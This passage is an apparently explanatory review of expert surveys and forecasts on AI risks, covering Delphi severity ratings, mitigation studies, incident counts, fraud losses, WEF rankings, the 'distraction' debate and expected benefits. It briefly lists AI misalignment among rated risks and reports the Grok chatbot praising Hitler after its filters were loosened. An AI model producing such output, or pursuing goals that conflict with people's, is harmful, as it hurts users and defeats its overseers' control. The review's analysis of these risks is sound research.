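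| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Below 3.44 | 17% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

False information is among the top five risks by mean severity, while environmental harm and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) are not. Yet the experts thought both were more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. They were apparently almost certain that false information would do moderate damage, and less sure how much the other two would do. Only 0.05 points separate the top five, so their order means very little.

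Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is the study's most widely quoted result, but the count depends on the 10% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel might have put this risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across that level.

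### What safeguards might change

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, but they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" at 11% each. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

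Panel members gave different reasons for this persistence. One argued that dangerous abilities are hard to predict because they emerge as developers build larger systems. Another thought power would stay concentrated because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it. A safety filter on a model can't do much about this concentration of power, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that competition policy and labour protections would help more.

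The largest reductions, of eight to ten percentage points, were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, that work on them may already have begun, or that the figures may simply have had further to fall. The last explanation is probably incomplete, because the proportional reductions also differed. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 58%, compared with 29% for environmental harm.

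The organisers described the scenario in a single sentence, so it is hard to say what the experts thought would cause these reductions. One panel member imagined controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. Another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third thought of labels showing where content came from, takedowns and better choices for users. A fourth objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety.

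Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short. They feared that a more specific one, such as spending a given share of GDP, would focus people on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore can't be attributed to any particular policy, and some of it may just reflect a habit of choosing round numbers. One expert noticed that estimates typically shifted by about five points between the scenarios and asked how much of that shift came from this habit.

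### Who is exposed, and who should act

The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are people whose lives are affected by AI's decisions, whether or not they use it, such as someone whose bank uses AI to refuse them a loan. AI developers mostly got vulnerability ratings of 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, new regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2.

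The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 for most of them. Affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. The main argument for giving developers this responsibility is that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several risks at once.

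Some panel members disagreed. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another thought that companies that replace call-centre staff with chatbots should look after those workers, and that the chatbots' developers should not have to, just as nobody expects makers of solar panels to look after coal miners. A third, writing about fraud, compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible but are not themselves responsible for crime.

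More evidence is unlikely to settle these disputes. Who is vulnerable is largely a question of fact, but who should be responsible depends partly on how much blame people think someone deserves for causing harm, profiting from it or being able to prevent it. The experts agreed most often about extreme cases, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

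Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem in these results. A developer that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Manufacturers of aircraft and medicines face the same problem, but the law makes them meet safety standards and pay for the harm they do. The researchers argue that comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

The experts thought information, national security and finance were the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. "Information" includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Health care also scored highly for privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants scored low, as did "other services", but one expert pointed out that the latter includes charities and religious organisations. In 2022, a cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed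 the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including many separated from their families by war or migration.

### What worries the experts most

The organisers also showed all 272 experts the full list of risks and asked each to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and the "loss of consensus reality" (21.6%), in which people no longer share a basic picture of the facts.

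No risk came close to getting votes from a majority of the experts. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received votes from 12.5% of them, and even the top risk got only about twice that share. Competitive dynamics and false information ranked in the top five for severity but not for concern. The gap was wider for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

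The two questions had different respondents because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while anyone could name overreliance as a concern. A scale of deaths and dollars may also measure overreliance poorly. One expert who chose it described a slow loss of judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. Another chose the loss of human agency because the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. The outcomes could come later, so a forecast of harm by 2030 would miss most of that concern.

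### When a catastrophe has already happened

The experts' written reasons show that they did not all interpret the severity scale the same way. One divided $100 billion by the five years of the forecast, a fair reading of the instructions, and wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". Another said the same about cyberattacks. On that reading, a catastrophe by 2030 is almost certain even if AI does not improve.

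Another fraud expert considered a criminal using AI to manipulate someone with access to a hospital or power grid, and gave a 5% chance of "severe" harm, one level below catastrophic. The two experts might have agreed on how much fraud there will be and how likely an attack on a hospital is. Their answers differed because the first was adding up ordinary losses and the second was imagining a disaster.

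Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few extreme answers can raise substantially. If one expert in ten thinks a risk has already passed the threshold and puts all 100 points on "catastrophic", the mean will be at least 10%, even if everyone else gives a catastrophe no chance. For environmental harm, which only 34 people considered themselves qualified to rate, four such answers would be enough to bring the mean above 10%. Without checking in the data how much the highest answers contribute, readers can't tell whether a mean of 12% comes from most experts seeing a modest risk or a few seeing a near-certainty.

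The scale also measures losses without subtracting gains. One panel member calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the lost pay would total $100 billion and count as catastrophic. The expert thought this could easily happen in a future where most people were better off.

Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function are less accurate for certain groups, and patients whose kidney function is overestimated may die waiting for a transplant. But if their insurance won't pay for a more accurate blood test, the alternative to the formula may be no test. The survey did not specify whether experts should count all the deaths or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented.

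Vasco Grilo raised a similar problem in the only public comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which Slattery (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced the study and summarised its results. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If the answer was "not much", he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with everything because it is becoming part of everything.

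The objection is stronger for environmental harm than for AI misalignment, which can't exist without AI. An expert who chose environmental harm as a top concern wrote that the problem was already severe without AI, although AI added significantly to it. A second set of ratings, for a world in which AI stayed as it was in 2025, would have helped answer Grilo's question.

Saeri and colleagues respond to criticism of the scale by saying they needed a common measure for harms as different as deaths and voter suppression. They adapted existing scales and had six experts explain their reasoning as they tried out the survey. They think a better scale would need its own Delphi study. The scale did not fit AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, because none of the ten kinds of harm applied directly to AI systems. They left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned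 readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

They are less cautious when they compare their results with safety limits in other fields. They cite American guidelines on dams and write that many regulators would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), quotes Neil Thompson, another of the study's leaders, making the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is reasonable for a pathogen that kills a million people, but much weaker for thousands of separate frauds that add up to 100 billion dollars, because safety limits for dams and aircraft are about accidents.

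### Who chose to answer

The organisers can't tell how much worried volunteers raised the ratings, because they did not survey the experts who stayed away and have no response rate for the people who volunteered through the public form.

Because the experts rated only risks in their own fields, the ranking also compares different groups of people. The group of 34 who rated environmental harm differed from the group of 125 who said they had expertise in misalignment. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic by temperament, environmental harm will look more severe than it is. Saeri and colleagues could have asked everyone about every risk, but then most answers would have come from people who knew little about the subject. They suggest that future studies weight the answers to make the sample more representative, as LEAP does.

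Many panel members also co-authored the paper, which has 188 authors, according to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Some work for organisations with an interest in AI or its regulation. The core team of five designed the study and the experts answered anonymously, which limits what any one person could gain by exaggerating, but a shared outlook could still affect the results.

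### Why the 24 figures have no total

If 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but only if the risks were independent. In that case, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be at most 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%. The individual chances can't simply be added, because the total would be an impossible 180%.

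The 18 risks overlap. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model without testing it properly, no regulator steps in, and terrorists use the model to make a pathogen that kills a million people. That one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so its 16.6% must overlap with some of the other figures. If all 18 risks came from the same few events, the overall chance could be only slightly higher than that of the most likely risk.

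MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures for this reason, and they never asked the experts for an overall probability. A minimum is still safe to give, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of any single one. Michael Noetel, who also helped lead the study, gave roughly this kind of minimum in the University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). He said the experts saw at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That figure is the chance of at least one of these outcomes, not of a million deaths alone.

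### What might work

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would reduce the risks or what those measures would cost. Other researchers have asked both questions, and their panels disagree about strict rules.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) published a much smaller Delphi study at RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. Over three online rounds in January and February 2025, they asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures was desirable and feasible as a way to give developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe. The harms considered included cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

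The experts rated most of the categories as uncertain on both counts, and by the final round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They also thought the US government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on who may do what |
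| | Mandatory safety standards |

Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to focus on measures that don't need the federal government. Examples include well-designed disclosure programmes, which let people report the risks they find, and "safe harbours", which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in AI systems. They expect progress to come mainly from the states, companies and non-governmental organisations.

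Experts in an earlier survey took a more favourable view of audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts rated 27 measures for technical feasibility and for effectiveness against four kinds of risk. Three stood out, each with more than 60% agreement for every kind of risk: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before its release, and assessing its risks before release. More than 40% of the experts also included each of these in their preferred combination of measures.

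The two results can be reconciled, because an outside audit may be an effective way to find dangerous flaws even if a law requiring one has little chance of passing. RAND's experts judged legal and political prospects as well as merit, and they considered only the United States. The panels agree more closely on disclosure, since incident reporting is one way to reveal risks.

Disagreement remains over voluntary action. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which published the 272-expert study's results online as *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that voluntary efforts are not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules and, for some risks, international coordination. The researchers based that conclusion mostly on developers' incentives, because their experts had not compared voluntary and compulsory measures. RAND's experts did compare them and preferred the voluntary ones,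 but a measure can rank as the most promising because it is the easiest to adopt and still not be enough.

One member of the larger panel suggested a compromise in which AI developers could jointly own an insurance company that set minimum safety standards, paid for shared research and policed its members. Developers would have a reason to join because a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. The expert thought small nudges from government could start such a scheme, but was less confident about cooperation between countries.

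## How do estimates of catastrophe compare with estimates of nearer harms?

Experts think a serious AI accident or attack is far more likely than a global catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. The median for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Most of the harm recorded so far has come from much smaller incidents, such as a scam or a faulty decision, and it is often hard to tell how much of it AI caused.

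### Counting incidents

Two public databases count AI incidents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025 in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's larger monitor uses software to collect incidents from news stories in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, roughly ten times the other database's rate.

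The two totals differ partly because human editors check every entry in the AI Incident Database. This makes its records better, but it grows more slowly and leans towards English-language news and well-known cases. Neither total shows how serious the incidents were, because a fatal accident counts the same as a scam or offensive chatbot output. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler after its developer, xAI, loosened its filters. Earlier that year, scammers used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a private relationship with him, and one woman nearly divorced her husband.

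More incidents could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

Slow harms hardly appear in these databases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that damage to jobs, education and people's independence tends to build up over time, with no single incident to report. It cites the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. That concentration is striking, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the losses.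 To say how many of the jobs AI destroyed, an economist would need to know how employment in those industries would have changed without it.

### How much online crime involves AI

The cost of fraud is easier to estimate. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, in just over a million complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI also reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time. These 22,364 complaints involved $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

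iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks the AI figure down by type of crime, and IC3 lists the totals for each type.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Fraud through business email | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |
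| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | Over $19 million | About 2% |

These shares could easily be too low. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the category as complaints that mention AI, and a victim who never realised that a voice was cloned won't mention it. The FBI warned that the figures may be understated. iTnews takes the small share of investment fraud as a sign that most victims can't recognise AI's role. That may be right, but the share would also be small if most of the criminals had not used AI.

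The total of 893 million dollars may also overstate the harm AI caused, because it covers losses in crimes linked to AI, and some of those losses would have happened anyway. A criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email might have got the money with one written by hand.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) adjusts for unreported crime using a 2017 government survey in which only about 14% of victims of financial fraud went to law enforcement. It multiplies the FBI's figures by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for the part linked to AI. The report calls this conservative because some studies put the reporting rate at 4% or 5%. But the method assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones. If people are more likely to report losing their savings than losing $50, the true total is lower. The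 multiplier also doesn't correct for scams in which nobody noticed the use of AI, because it scales up only the cases in which somebody did.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already cost more than 20 billion dollars a year. The American data don't support that figure for the United States alone, even after the multiplication. Worldwide losses could be that high, but only if the rest of the world loses more than twice as much as the US or AI plays a much larger part in scams than victims notice.

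### What LEAP's forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about several harms well short of a global catastrophe. For an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The causes forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and forecasters named transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

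So the typical forecaster was imagining something like a failed power grid, and did not need to believe in machines with goals of their own. The death threshold is also low enough that one badly run hospital system or one airliner crash could meet it, so the public's 35% estimate seems surprisingly low for a period of more than 24 years.

The panel also forecast the losses that people will report to the FBI from online crime of every kind, with or without AI. The experts' medians were:

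| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, losses are about 52% higher in the rapid scenario. Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through faked voices and video, automated selection of victims, and personalised messages. Those with the highest forecasts argued that AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits change slowly.

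Even the rapid forecast, however, has losses growing more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses rose from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to nearly 21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. From 2025 to 2031, they would grow by about 22% a year in the rapid scenario and about 14% in the slow one. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about 86 billion dollars in 2031. The experts allow for this, giving a one-in-four chance of 93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. But judging by their median forecast, they seem to expect the growth of online crime to slow, whether because of better defences or a shortage of new victims.

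To measure political harm, the institute used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress strengthens tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

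These numbers alone are not a forecast that rapid AI progress puts democracy at risk. Someone can think the count will most likely stay at two and still see a 25% chance of four. To isolate the effect of AI, a reader would also need the chance of four or more authoritarian states under slow progress.

### Why 16% and 21.5% are hard to compare

LEAP's harm event invites a comparison with the Delphi study, because both use a figure of 100 billion dollars. The institute reports that, if a harm event happens, forecasters gave even odds that it will come by 2035. It then gives a one-in-four chance of one by 2031 without repeating the condition. If the condition applies to both dates, the overall chance for 2031 is:

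0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%, or about 16%

For superforecasters it is 0.70 × 0.25, or 17.5%. These are approximations, because the figures are medians.

The 25% could also be an unconditional estimate for 2031, but that fits badly with the 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5). Experts would then expect 25 points of risk by 2031 and only six more in the next four years, even as AI systems became more capable. The conditional reading is more plausible, so 16% is the better estimate.

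Saeri and colleagues' experts, meanwhile, gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. At first sight the two results are the wrong way round. LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths where the Delphi catastrophe needs more than a million, and it can come from any kind of AI failure or misuse. It ought to be the likelier of the two. The differences in design explain how it can come out lower:

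| | LEAP harm event | Delphi catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| Money | $100 billion from an event | More than $100 billion, added up over five years |
| Other ways to qualify | None | Seven, including loss of democracy, privacy or public trust |
| Causes covered | Any AI-driven event | Dangerous capabilities only |
| Assumption about safeguards | None stated | No new ones |
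| Summary figure | Median | Mean |
| Result | About 16% by 2031 | 21.5% by late 2030 |

The Delphi study and LEAP use the same money threshold, but a Delphi expert could add separate frauds together to reach it, and those combined frauds would probably not count as an event under LEAP.

Intangible harm widens the gap further. The scale that MIT FutureTech published with the study lists a "total surveillance state" and the global breakdown of truth and trust as catastrophic outcomes. Its instructions were for experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. An expert who expected few deaths and modest losses, but thought AI might lock an authoritarian government in place worldwide, should therefore have put points on "catastrophic". The same expert could have given a low answer to LEAP's question without contradiction.

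The assumption about safeguards may matter just as much. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities falls to 12%, which is below LEAP's 16%. LEAP's forecasters had to decide for themselves what governments and companies would do. Someone who accepted both Delphi figures, and thought there was a 37% chance of no new safeguards and a 63% chance of pragmatic ones, would arrive at:

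0.37 × 21.5% + 0.63 × 12% = 15.5%

That match is a coincidence of the weights, but it shows that the scenario alone could account for the whole difference.

Comparing a Delphi mean with a LEAP median probably also widens the gap. Specialisation may contribute too, since the Delphi experts rated risks in their own specialities, while LEAP draws on computer scientists, economists and technologists with a wider spread of interests. But LEAP's superforecasters are the least specialised of all and gave a higher figure than its experts, which weakens this explanation. Chance does not explain the gap well either, because LEAP's 15.5% lies just outside the Delphi estimate's 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

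Nobody can tell how much each difference contributes without asking the same people both questions, but the two panels may disagree very little about what will happen by 2031.

Other forecasts differ much more. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill at least 1,000 people or do at least 200 billion dollars of damage before 2032. The forecast appears on a 2023 page for a related question about cyberattacks that use language models. The Metaculus event has higher thresholds than LEAP's for both deaths and damage and excludes deliberate misuse, yet its probability is more than twice as high. Differences in wording can't be the main explanation, since nearly all of them should make the Metaculus probability lower. These forecasters seem either to expect more trouble or to have a looser idea of what an AI malfunction is.

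### The World Economic Forum's rankings

Outside the AI field, the best-known ranking of global dangers comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks over three periods. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" moves up and down the list more than almost anything else on it:

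| Risk | 2026 | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade wars | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |

AI ranks eighth this year but 30th over two years because the World Economic Forum used two different questions. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% of them, or about 50 people, picked AI. For the longer periods, they rated the likely severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the averages. A risk that worries a few people intensely can therefore rank much higher on the first question than on the second.

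The Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's dangers as still distant or count them under other risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation. If they count them under other risks, AI's 30th place is a poor measure of how much harm they expect from it. Disinformation ranks second on the two-year list and "cyber insecurity" sixth, and AI contributes to both. The Delphi study, by contrast, covered only AI risks and listed AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks among them.

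These ranks are not probabilities, and each depends on what else is on the list, so AI could climb because people had become less worried about floods. The respondents came from the Forum's network in business, government, universities and other organisations, and most would not call themselves AI specialists. Of the 1,302 people whose answers the Forum used, 1,105 rated severity, between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The survey is best read as a record of what leaders were worried about at that time. It agrees with the forecasting panels in one respect, in that respondents expected AI to be among the risks whose severity grows most between the two-year and ten-year outlooks.

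### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think reports on catastrophe are themselves harmful. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. They and others argue that officials, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and that what they spend on speculative dangers can't help people already harmed by biased decisions, faked pornography or disinformation. Critics also suspect that technology companies benefit, because a debate about future machines draws attention away from what their products do now.

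According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. The article focuses more on who sets the priorities. One of its authors has accused wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article gives the example of disinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before chatbots existed.

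*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. LEAP's figures show why this principle is appealing. A 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people gives an expected toll of 31 deaths, while a 1% chance of losing 800 million people gives 8 million. Many harm events would kill far more than the minimum of 50, but their death tolls would have to be enormously higher to close that gap. The obvious objection is that nobody can check the 1% probability behind the 8 million figure, whereas the victims of fraud and discrimination are real and can be counted.

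The other reply is that the two causes need not compete. Outside testing before release can reveal that a model is biased or that it can help design a pathogen. Incident reporting gives regulators evidence about both kinds of harm, and weak regulation and races between companies make both more likely. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists who published experiments on this question in 2025, also cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from one that builds up from many smaller harms. If the second kind is possible, dealing with present harms is part of preventing it.

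The overlap is only partial. A rule against discrimination in lending would do nothing about an engineered virus, and a limit on the most powerful models would not fix a credit-scoring program that has been unfair for ten years. Where the remedies differ, someone has to decide how to divide researchers and committee time between them.

The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York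 Times*. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

The alarming stories raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, though concern about these harms should have fallen if the critics were right. This rating rose by 0.12 in the third, but that change was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

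The only sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

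The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. People can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a minister with one budget can't fund everything. The critics' main complaint is about ministers, editors and grant-makers, and testing it would require following budgets, laws and news coverage over several years.

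Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention enough to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation and another at the Centre for Future Generations, and they start from the view that governing AI well requires an engaged public. They therefore advise people worried about catastrophe to talk more about nearer harms.

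## What benefits do experts expect, and how are they weighed against the risks?

Experts expect that rapid AI progress would bring far fewer deaths from infectious disease, longer lives and much faster economic growth in rich countries. They also think it would make a global catastrophe about five times as likely. The economist Charles Jones has modeled how to weigh such gains against the risk of extinction. The result depends mostly on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, and on whether AI also lengthens their lives.

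### Longer lives, faster growth, little extra happiness

LEAP's organisers asked the panel about benefits in its tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, just after the wave on catastrophes. They again asked for conditional forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

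Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of 1.15 million deaths. Superforecasters and the public expect a smaller difference. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would help much in the near term, because they blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty.

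Life expectancy in the United States is now 79 years. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. These are "period" figures, which show how long a newborn would live if that year's death rates never changed, so they don't predict how long anyone alive today will live. The 16-year gain in the rapid scenario would exceed the 13 years that Americans gained between 1946 and 2023. Many forecasters expected the rich to gain most of the extra years. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the US could raise its life expectancy just by catching up.

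Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025. In the same scenario, the median expert expects them to grow by close to 6% in 2050, no faster than they averaged in the 2000s. They would still grow faster than advanced economies, but the gap would shrink from 2.4 percentage points to about one. Some forecasters feared that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

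The panel also estimated the average amount that Americans who use chatbots would have to be paid to give them up for a month. The median estimate was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Forecasters noted that a minority of heavy users raise the average, so the typical user probably values the technology much less.

Forecasters expected life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however AI develops. The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 barely changed the average, so forecasters saw little reason to expect AI to change it much. Some expected the new wealth to stay with a few people, or worried that people no longer needed at work would lose their sense of purpose.

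### What economists expect

Economists are more cautious about growth than LEAP's mixed panel. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of their views, compared the forecasts of 69 economists with those of 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

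| Group | 2050, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect long-run growth of about 1.7% a year, so even the economists' 2.5% is optimistic. Growing by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make an economy about 27% larger after 25 years.

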